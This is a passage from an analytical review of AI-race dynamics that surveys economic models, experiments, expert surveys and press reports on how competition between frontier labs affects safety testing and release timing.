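Under a different assumption, no shared loss would be large enough to guarantee testing. Suppose the risk jumps to 9% as soon as either lab skips testing, because one unsafe system is enough to do the damage. A lab whose rival skips then faces a 9% risk whatever it does, so testing would cost it 3 without reducing the risk. Both labs could therefore keep skipping even at L = 1,000. If L is above 37.5, both could also keep testing, and the outcome depends on what each lab expects the other to do.

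Tan's *The Suicide Region* reaches a similarly bleak result about the United States and China. In a later version, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a higher risk of catastrophe does not deter the race and widens the range of conditions in which the players deploy AI at a loss to society. Tan attributes this to a cancellation effect: a loss that hits both sides no matter who moves first does not affect the choice between moving and waiting. Damages that fall only on the careless side would still influence a lab's decision. In the variant with the 9% jump, damages of about 33 would be enough to make a lab test even when its rival is careless.

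### Racing to the Precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let teams choose any level of safety instead of only two. Their model has five ingredients:

- **Capability (c)** is how good a team is at building AI. Each team draws it at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race. When μ is small, cutting corners can decide it.
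- **Safety (s)** is the team's choice, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- **Enmity (e)** is how much a team minds another team's success. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- **The number of teams (n).**
- **Information.** Teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's.

The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team with a capability of 1.4 that chooses safety of 0.9 scores 0.5, so it loses to a team with a capability of 1.2 and safety of 0.5, which scores 0.7. The probability that the winner's AI avoids disaster equals the winner's safety, regardless of the loser's precautions, so this race ends in disaster half the time.

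When teams know nothing, lowering safety by a tiny amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(e × n). If that formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety. Under this formula, more teams or more enmity mean less safety. The table applies the paper's formulas to μ = 2.

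| Risk of disaster | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams can see when a risk is worth taking. If every team's capability is public, the leading team takes only as many precautions as it can without losing its lead. Its safety equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, so it is less careful when a rival is close behind.

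Both results have exceptions. When enmity and μ are low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. Extra teams can also lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal (high μ). At μ = 10 and enmity 1, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the strongest of five teams is less likely to be weak than the strongest of two.

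These results come from the scoring rule, under which each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. If testing also improved the product, much of the conflict between safety and a high score would disappear. The model has no cloud partner and no money changes hands before the race ends, so nothing in it corresponds to a bill or an investor.

### When labs can react to each other

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change how fast they advance at any time and respond to each other, whereas each team chooses only once in the models so far. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster could end both firms' profits for good, but only while the more advanced firm's capability is above the level that safety knowledge has reached. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink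 with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

The firms can race, which means going at full speed for ever, or pace themselves by keeping to the speed of safety. Which of these can last depends on how the danger of racing compares with two amounts:

- **(1 − g) × (α − β)** is the extra growth in profits if both firms race instead of pacing.
- **(1 − g) × α** is the extra growth a firm gets from its own racing, before counting what its rival does.

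With one set of the paper's values (α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5), the two danger thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, permanent pacing fails because either firm does better by racing. Above 1, racing fails because a firm gains by slowing for a while even against a rival that never slows. Between 0.5 and 1, either racing or pacing can last. Both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about just by slowing down. In an example with the danger at 0.9, a slightly leading firm that slows while its rival races on ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced, which is enough to keep it racing.

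In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger favours restraint, the opposite of Tan's result. The leading firm determines the danger, so it can reduce its own risk somewhat by slowing down, at least until its rival catches up. The models differ on whether a single lab's caution makes the world safer, which depends partly on the technology. A lab near the frontier has more reason to be careful if its own system is the likely source of harm than if any of several systems could cause it.

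Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can't see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it, and a rival sees the capability only once it is deployed. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed and the delay is six months, a cheating firm can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival responds. For some middle levels of danger, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten the delay.

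Fudenberg and Koh's result conflicts with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that teams are safest when they know least. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose once, so they can use what they learn only to judge how much risk to take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to detect cheating and race in response, and that threat deters both from cheating. Real labs release models repeatedly and watch one another, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to their situation.

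The result depends on the firms' fear of losing all their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find restraint easier if they also bore some of society's losses, as liability would make them do. The model includes no cloud partner and assumes that development costs nothing.

### A crowded industry

A cloud company's money can keep another lab in the race, so it matters how an extra competitor affects safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed and the risk rises.

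When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so, as Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." This could explain why executives warn about AI while spending billions on building it. It would also give them a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since rules that bind everyone would relieve the pressure on each firm to race.

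Most of this follows from the assumption that resources a firm uses for speed can't be used for safety. The paper's summary of the model mentions firms and several kinds of government policy but no cloud partner, though it does include a result about resources. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few competitors, it can also make the outcome safer, because each firm can work on both speed and safety. Above the critical number of firms, it makes the outcome more dangerous.

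### How much of the hurry comes from rivalry

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the causes of the race. In the model, three labs pass through a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) takes the length of this period, 18 months at full speed, from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Each lab uses a fixed 5% of its compute for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between research on more capable models and serving customers. Faster capabilities research leaves less time to learn how to make each stage safe.

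Gan asks how much danger a lab would have to avoid before it accepted one more month of delay. The measure is cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk added up over the whole period. The answer has three parts:

- **Discounting, 0.25% a month.** A lab prefers its money sooner.
- **The hazard externality, 0.50%.** Each of the three labs counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, so delay has to achieve three times as much before the lab thinks it worthwhile.
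- **The contest, 7.5%.** A lab that delays alone falls behind in the competition for commercial leadership. A one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by about 2.5.

With N labs, the sum is r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π. The discount rate r is 0.25% a month, κ measures how much a head start matters (0.075), and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (0.5). For three labs, the total is about 8.3%. If one rule bound all three, none would lose ground by waiting and together they would take the whole danger into account, so only the 0.25% would remain.

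| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, no reward for a head start | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

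Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction a common rule achieves. If Gan instead starts by making each lab count all the danger its own research adds, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest after that accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. Averaged over both orders, the contest's share is 65%.

The 75% risk is a judgment from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on research, then chooses the contest strength that makes them do so, rather than estimating that strength from market data. The first two parts of the sum come to only 0.75%, so the contest had to account for the remaining 7.5%. As Gan acknowledges, the large number mostly follows from the starting assumptions.

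A lower starting risk weakens the result. At a starting risk of 25%, the contest accounts for 44% of the reduction on average. Below about 12%, discounting and the hazard externality alone push labs past the assumed 50%, so no contest strength is consistent with that assumption. Surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5–10%, though the researchers were not asked specifically about a full-speed takeoff.

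The model also leaves out cloud partners and income from customers. It assumes that racing labs care only about what they will be worth at the end, and that each lab's compute doubles every six months however little it sells. This allows four or five competing labs to put 95% of their compute into research and 5% into safety, leaving none to serve customers. A lab that had to pay cloud bills could not operate this way.

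If the need for revenue made labs reserve more compute for customers, research would slow down. Cutting research's share of compute from 50% to 25% would lengthen the takeoff period from 18 months to about 22. But the revenue could buy more compute later, which is not included in the model, so the need to sell might slow a lab's research at first and speed it up later.

In Gan's model, one lab's restraint achieves fairly little. If a single lab adopts the common rule's near-pause, its rivals cut research only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction from binding all three labs. Gan therefore expects that voluntary measures such as the White House Accord, which sets no limit on speed, will not slow the race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, because in their model a firm that credibly commits to caution leads its rivals to slow down too. In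 Gan's model, rivals might slow down or speed up after a small act of restraint, depending on how large the prize is compared with the rest of a lab's value. Gan's main numbers are exactly at the point between these two responses, where rivals do not react to a small act of restraint at all.

Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace without a common rule if they all published their capabilities research immediately, because none could get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and keep some work private, which restores part of the reason to race.

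### Who should give up compute for safety

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who wants one lab to do more safety research and must decide whether to take the compute from customers or from capability research. The lab starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Taking enough compute from customers to raise the safety share to about 15% lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Doing more of the safety research early lowers the risk to 51% for the same loss to customers, because what the lab learns early protects every later stage.

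Taking compute from capability research also hurts customers, because it delays both better models and the extra compute customers could use once the research is finished. Taking compute directly from customers does less harm if they would receive more than 63.5% of the compute at that point, and more harm if they would receive less. But if a lab already spends more than 64% of its compute on capability research, further cuts to that research cause so little delay that they do less harm than taking compute from customers, whatever share customers would later receive.

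Gan applies this to Anthropic's prospectus. In the first half of 2026, at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending went on something other than serving paying customers. That is above the 64% threshold, so on this figure the funding for safety should come from capability research. The equivalent figure for 2025 was 62%, just below the threshold. Both figures include free users, Anthropic's own use of Claude and some safety work as well as capability research, so the true research share could be below 64% in both years.

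The pressure argument usually holds that products crowd out safety. On Gan's reading of the 2026 accounts, the compute for more safety work should come from building the next model, and customers could keep their existing services. But this result depends on how Gan values lost services. Gan counts them as a loss to customers, but a lab would also lose income it needs to pay its suppliers. The model includes no suppliers and represents rivals only through a 12-month limit on delay.

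### Adding a cloud partner

In the invented example, a minimum commitment to a cloud partner doesn't by itself change a lab's incentive to skip testing. If each lab owes 2 whatever happens, every payoff in the table falls by 2, and skipping still adds 2.2. The commitment matters if the losing lab can't pay it. Suppose the loser goes under, which lowers its payoff by another 5. Winning is then worth 15 more than losing, up from 10, and L has to exceed 112.5 before testing is the better choice. A large bill therefore gives a lab more reason to hurry if losing would ruin it. Anthropic's cash reserves should keep this pressure weak for now, though its bills grow in later years.

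A revenue share weakens a lab's incentive to skip testing. If the partner takes 20% of the prize, winning is worth 8 to the lab, and testing is the better choice once L exceeds 60 instead of 75. By the same logic, the cap on OpenAI's payments to Microsoft slightly strengthens OpenAI's incentive to race.

If the lab skips, its partner's 20% share brings the partner an extra 0.6, but the risk of disaster rises by 4 percentage points. The partner would therefore want the lab to skip unless a disaster would cost the partner more than 15. A partner with a large business to protect may well have that much to lose, but one that expects the lab to take the blame does not, and would press the lab to skip.

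Impatient investors could also matter. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to sustain when a firm cares less about the future, if the danger keeps growing as the firms get further ahead of safety. The effect looks small in Gan's numbers, where doubling the discount rate, with the contest unchanged, would raise the 8.3% only to 9%. By that measure rivalry matters much more than investors' impatience, but the comparison depends on Gan's assumption about how strong the contest is.

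A partner's investment changes both the number of labs at the frontier and how much each can spend. If Amazon and Google had not paid for Anthropic's compute, there might be one fewer serious competitor, which is safer in most of these models. For labs already in the race, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result implies that the money improves safety when there are few firms and reduces it when there are many. They give no threshold for deciding which case describes the industry today. The effect also depends on which lab gets the money. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public, the leader is as careful as its lead allows, so an investment that helps the second lab catch up makes the leader less careful.

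Shared ownership has the opposite effect. In the example, one of the two labs always wins the prize of 10. An investor with equal stakes in both gains nothing from the race and bears part of any disaster, so it would want both to test however small L is. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) makes a similar change to Armstrong and colleagues' model by giving the losers part of the winner's gains, which is equivalent to lowering enmity. In the earlier table, halving enmity among five teams that know everyone's capability cuts the risk from 67% to 45%.

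The stakes have to be fairly even, though. If one lab skips alone, it gains 2.2 and its rival loses 3.8. An owner with all of one lab and a tenth of the other would gain 2.2 from the first and lose only 0.38 from the second, so it would still want its own lab to skip. Google, which owns DeepMind outright and has a minority stake in Anthropic, looks more like this owner than the neutral investor. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and planned a large stake in OpenAI, which would give it a more balanced interest.

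An investor's preference also makes no difference unless the labs act on it. Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, and Anthropic's managers gain nothing when OpenAI wins. They would choose to test only if they treated each dollar OpenAI lost as a loss of at least 58 cents to themselves. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) proposes that companies and governments share control of one AI system, which would give them less reason to race to build their own. It warns that this may be hard to reconcile with antitrust law. An investor with enough power over two labs to stop them racing at the expense of safety could also stop them competing on price, which the FTC and the CMA exist to prevent.

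## What experiments and expert surveys find

The models in the previous section assume that each lab works out which choice serves it best. Experiments can test whether people in a race choose that way, and surveys can collect the views of specialists who follow the industry, but neither method involves directly observing what happens inside a lab.

### A race between strangers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, ran the closest test so far. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a quiz on the rules. Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended on their own and others' choices.

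Software paired the players at random, and each represented a company in a race for "technological supremacy". The rules were these:

- In every round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps.
- Unsafe also pays about 3 pence more per round, whatever the rival does.
- The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20% chance of being the last.
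- The player with more steps wins £2, and a tie splits the prize.
- A winner, or a player who ties, may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance is the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

Before each choice, the screen showed what both players had done in the previous round, along with earnings, accumulated risk and progress. Players didn't know who their rival was or when the race would end.

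Suppose two players reach round six of the 60% version. One has always chosen Safe and has 5 steps. The other has chosen Unsafe once and has 5.5. The table shows what each can expect to earn from the race if this round is the last.

| Player and choice | If the rival chooses Safe | If the rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Behind, chooses Safe | £0.11 | £0.10 |
| Behind, chooses Unsafe | £1.03 | £0.13 |
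| Ahead, chooses Safe | £1.93 | £1.03 |
| Ahead, chooses Unsafe | £1.74 | £1.73 |

The player who is behind does better with Unsafe whatever the leader chooses, because only Unsafe offers a chance of a tie. The leader should choose Safe if the rival will, since another Unsafe choice raises the risk of a setback from 10% to 20%. But if the leader expects the rival to choose Unsafe, choosing Unsafe too protects the lead. The race will probably continue, so both players also have to think about later rounds.

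### What predicted unsafe choices

Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and about 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. (One figure caption in the paper reverses this result, but the summary statistics confirm it.) Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but people were no more careful. Yet two players who always chose Safe would average £1.18 each from the race, while two who always chose Unsafe at the 90% level would average £0.14.

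The researchers added the 10% version after the first results surprised them. The gap between 10% and the higher levels was only just statistically significant, and the groups differed in other ways. South Africans made up 69% of the players in the 10% version but 23% in the 60% version. Once the researchers controlled for nationality and other personal details, the level of risk no longer had a clear effect.

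Participants who picked riskier gambles before the race were also no more likely to choose Unsafe during it. Each picked one of six coin-flip gambles, ranging from a certain 56 pence to a bet that paid either 4 pence or £1.40. A single gamble is a crude measure of temperament, though, so this is weak evidence that temperament is irrelevant.

After these predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked at what had happened earlier in each race. The next table shows the results of their fullest analysis, which covers 2,888 choices, converted to odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means no association, and a ratio above 1 means that Unsafe was more likely.

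| Possible influence | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's last choice was Unsafe (own was Safe) | 1.83 | 1.26 to 2.67 |
| Each step ahead (both last chose Safe) | 0.74 | 0.56 to 1.00 |
| Own first choice was Unsafe | 1.24 | 0.99 to 1.56 |
| Maximum risk of 60% instead of 10% | 0.88 | 0.62 to 1.25 |
| Maximum risk of 90% instead of 10% | 0.83 | 0.61 to 1.12 |
| One gamble bolder | 0.98 | 0.92 to 1.04 |

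For a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, an odds ratio of 1.83 means the chance rises to about 65%. A one-step lead, with an odds ratio of 0.74, lowers it to about 43%.

The paper's title is based on the result in the second row, which is barely significant (p = 0.048) and loses significance (p = 0.113) when the analysis leaves out players' first choices. The result also applies only after both players have chosen Safe. When a player's own last choice was Unsafe, being ahead went with slightly more Unsafe play. The claim "Falling behind drives unsafe development" is therefore stronger than the data support.

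The rival's last choice is a better predictor, and it fits the leader's side of the worked example. But in an analysis that allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others from the start, the link was less than half as strong and no longer quite significant (p = 0.057). Fernández Domingos and Han say that none of these associations isolates a cause. Most of the variation in people's choices remains unexplained.

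The history of play explains behaviour in these races somewhat better than the level of risk or personal boldness does. Fernández Domingos and Han attribute the pattern partly to a fear of falling behind, but they did not measure fear, and the first table shows that a calm player calculating the best move could behave the same way. The rules also encourage the pattern, because a loser never suffers a setback and a player who is far behind therefore has almost nothing to lose by taking risks. A real lab in second place could still cause an accident and suffer the consequences.

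A larger limitation is that every participant competed against a rival under the same rules, so the experiment can't show whether people take more risks in a race than they would alone.

### Other simulated races

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), whose team included both researchers from the earlier study, ran a follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse*, in which language models played the game in groups of two to five. Adding players had no consistent effect on how often the language models chose Unsafe, whereas most of the economic models predict more risk in a crowded race. But language models are poor stand-ins for executives. Some could recite the rules but lost track of the score, and changing the answer format could change their later moves.

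Role-playing games come closer to conditions in a real lab. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and technology companies over several simulated years. The company teams generally ended up racing. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Teams usually cooperated only when a government stepped in, and even then they often deceived each other.

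This evidence comes from the recollections of three people who ran the games. The designers built the game around a race and wanted to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so players had good reason to expect a race. The games show how easily people slip into a double message about safety, but there was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of that came from competition.

### What 272 specialists believe

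*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The 272 participants came from 37 countries and answered in September, October and November 2025. All three rounds were completed by 214 of them.

The study compared 24 risks, including "competitive dynamics", which it defined as AI developers or states racing for strategic or economic advantage, "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". This definition includes the effect that the pressure argument has to establish, which is that competition makes unsafe releases more likely. Experts judged how much harm competitive dynamics would do, but they were not asked whether competition has this effect.

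For each risk, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion). Competitive dynamics scored 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. Experts put the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics by 2030 at 16.6% (95% interval 12.0% to 21.6%) if companies and governments carried on as usual. They gave higher chances for dangerous capabilities (21.5%), weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%) and the centralisation of power (18.0%).

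Experts thought the chance of a catastrophe from racing would fall to about 7% if companies and governments took practical, affordable precautions. The chance of one from dangerous capabilities would fall proportionally less, to 12%. Many of the experts apparently think ordinary policy could ease the problem of racing, although the study didn't specify the precautions.

The high ranking comes from a small part of the panel, because experts rated only the risks they said they knew about and just 68 claimed expertise in competitive dynamics. When Saeri and colleagues asked everyone on the panel to pick their three greatest concerns, racing was not among the five most common answers. The specialists may understand the danger better than others do, or they may have chosen to study it because it already worried them.

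For nearly all the risks, experts assigned the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They assigned comparatively little to infrastructure providers, which include cloud companies, and judged them the least vulnerable group. This is hard to reconcile with the evidence that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's approval. But the category also includes companies that supply only data, and the question treated cloud companies as suppliers, when they may also invest in labs and distribute their products.

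Experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were. On racing, one expected companies to release models even when their own staff thought serious harm was probable, as car and chemical makers had done. Another thought companies could ease the race with "a little bit of coordination", perhaps by forming a jointly owned insurer to police one another. The study set no threshold for consensus on severity, so its averages can hide such differences.

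Some of the experts had nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers. Only nine of the experts worked at frontier AI companies. The studies also share contributors, so agreement among them is weaker support than agreement among studies by separate groups would be. Han, who co-wrote the race experiment, contributed to the Delphi study, and Saeri helped to write the report on the role-playing games.

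### What lab employees have told researchers

There seems to be no published survey, with a stated method, of whether employees across the frontier labs have felt pressure to release a model too soon. Some employees have chosen to speak out, but nobody knows how many of their colleagues agree.

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) included lab staff in its survey, but asked what labs should do. One proposal was that labs should tell each other before deploying powerful models, which might ease a race between them. It received the least support of any item. Lab staff supported it somewhat more than people from civil society did, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

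*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which participants named the need to make money from AI as one force that would push labs to release new capabilities. But of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. A lab could use such a model to speed up its own work while denying it to competitors. Competition might therefore delay a release even when the need for revenue favours it, and a survey that asked only about "pressure to release" could miss this effect.

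### A better experiment

The £2 prize is tiny, and companies don't make decisions the way a single player does. Teams would be more realistic, with one member responsible for safety and another for income, and some players should have experience running product launches. A setback should also harm people outside the race, since in the present game only the winner bears the loss. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing longer races, as well as monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns, which would add some of the regulation their game lacks.

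To test the pressure argument, researchers would need to vary competition and debt separately. They could randomly assign teams to have a rival, a debt, both or neither. The debt would work like a minimum commitment to a cloud company. It would be due at the end however the team had done, and a team that couldn't pay would lose everything. Some teams could also have an investor who sees their progress and can withhold the next instalment. Random head starts would show whether being behind causes unsafe choices, because a team's position would no longer depend entirely on what it had already done.

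## How rivalry has affected release dates and safety testing

Labs launch their models publicly, so anyone can check whether a lab changed its plans soon after a competitor's release. Reporters and outside testers have also recorded how long some safety tests took. Nobody can test the effect of rivalry by experiment, because that would require adding and removing a real lab's competitors.

### How often the lead changes

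Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gives each model a single score based on more than 50 benchmarks (standardised tests). GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Seventeen models held the lead in turn from then until June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes Epoch's count as the lead changing hands 17 times, but Epoch counted models, and a new leading model often comes from the lab that already led. By Epoch's scores, OpenAI led with four models in a row from 11 December 2025 until at least the end of June 2026, apart from a near-tie with Anthropic in February. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, has more recently counted 12 changes between labs from March 2023 to November 2026. GPT-4 led for the first year of that period, so the lead has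 since passed between labs roughly every three months.

Many of these leads are too small to mean much. The top score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it rises about 2 points in seven weeks, but the uncertainty range around one model's score can span 9 points.

Labs launch models in quick succession, but not always because they have lost the lead. OpenAI was already ahead when it released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April. It may have wanted to stay ahead, or the models may simply have been ready. A lab that earns most of its money from recent models, as Anthropic does, also has a reason to launch while it leads.

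### Google after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, responded by declaring a "code red" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). On 6 February 2023 Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, one day before Microsoft presented its new Bing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", referring to Google. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March.

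Google would probably not have launched a chatbot as quickly as it did without the success of OpenAI's ChatGPT. It had announced a similar system, LaMDA, in May 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, but had let only limited groups try it.

The New York Times reported in April 2023 that two Google employees who reviewed AI products had tried to stop the release of Bard because they thought it made false and dangerous statements. Their manager said she had corrected mistakes in their assessment and added further risks to it. Google released Bard anyway, as a limited experiment. Google had no cloud partner to repay, so this is good evidence that rivalry alone can make a lab hurry a release.

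### OpenAI after Gemini 3

Three years later the roles had reversed.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 November | Google releases Gemini 3 Pro |
| 1 December | Altman declares a code red at OpenAI |
| 5 December | Press reports give 9 December as the new target for GPT-5.2 |
| 11 December | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 |

OpenAI postponed some products under its code red, but it apparently also brought the launch of GPT-5.2 forward. iClarified's *OpenAI Accelerates GPT-5.2 Launch to Next Week Amid 'Code Red' [Report]* (2025) relays a report in The Verge that OpenAI had planned the release for later in December and moved it up in response to Google. TechRadar's *OpenAI races Gemini 3 to the top with GPT‑5.2 drop this week* gives the same account, citing people close to the company's plans. In an internal memo described in The Decoder's *Altman memo*, Altman told staff that the new model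 beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests.

Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told reporters that GPT-5.2 was not a direct result of the code red, according to *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025). She must be right that OpenAI didn't build the model in ten days, but her denial is compatible with the reports because they concern only the launch date. If the reports are correct, the code red brought the launch forward by less than three weeks.

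It is unclear whether the earlier date reduced safety work. *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* reports that some employees asked for a later release so that they could improve the model, which does not necessarily mean they wanted more safety tests. The pace was also not unusual. GPT-5.2 came 28 days after GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.4 came 28 days after GPT-5.3 Codex the following spring, when OpenAI was ahead.

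### Launches in 2026

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. The two models are 0.3 points apart on Epoch's index. One company may have timed its launch to match the other's, but the dates can't show whether this happened or which company did it.

The best-documented sequence of the year came in November. The dates and prices below are from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

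| Date | Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 |
| 10 November | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | $2 / $10 until 30 November, then $4 / $20 |
| 17 November | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 |
| 18 November | Google's Gemini 4 Neon | $3 / $15 |

Before OpenAI launched GPT-6.2, Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon had each outperformed OpenAI's previous flagship on some measures, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). OpenAI then promoted GPT-6.2 Astra by claiming that it scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

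None of these accounts cites a source for OpenAI's motive. OpenAI must have had GPT-6.2 nearly finished when Fable 5.2 came out, because eight days is far too short to develop a model in response. It could still change the launch date, the advertising and the price. Anthropic and OpenAI had both charged $10 and $50 for their previous top models, and they cut those prices by 20% within eight days of each other. That looks like competition, though OpenAI could have planned its cut earlier. A price cut leaves less money from each sale to pay for compute, but it does not itself remove any safety tests.

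Governments can also affect when models are released. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request and made it broadly available only on 9 July.

### From six months of testing to a few days

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. Microsoft had already tried the model on Bing users in India by then, so the delay did not keep it from the public. People still often treat those six months as the standard that later models failed to meet.

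The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's staff squeezed tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet its May 2024 launch date, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The launch came one day before Google's annual developer conference, which may explain why the date was so firm, though this is only a guess based on the timing.

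In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days, sometimes less than a week, to assess its most powerful models. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the report relied on eight people familiar with the testing, who said testers had fewer resources as well as less time. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one current tester called the approach "reckless", and that some researchers said OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for risks such as models helping with biological weapons.

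The Financial Times report is the strongest evidence that safety testing shrank at a frontier lab. It drew on eight sources, which is a lot for one story, and they described cuts to a specific resource. The cause is less certain. The press linked the cuts to competition with Google, Meta and xAI, but OpenAI also had investors to satisfy and a fast-growing number of customers.

OpenAI replied that it still put safety first, and that it used automated tools and tested versions close to the final one. Automation helps with some tests, since a program can put thousands of dangerous questions to a model in an afternoon and check whether it refuses them. It helps much less when people have to invent new ways to misuse the model. One person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

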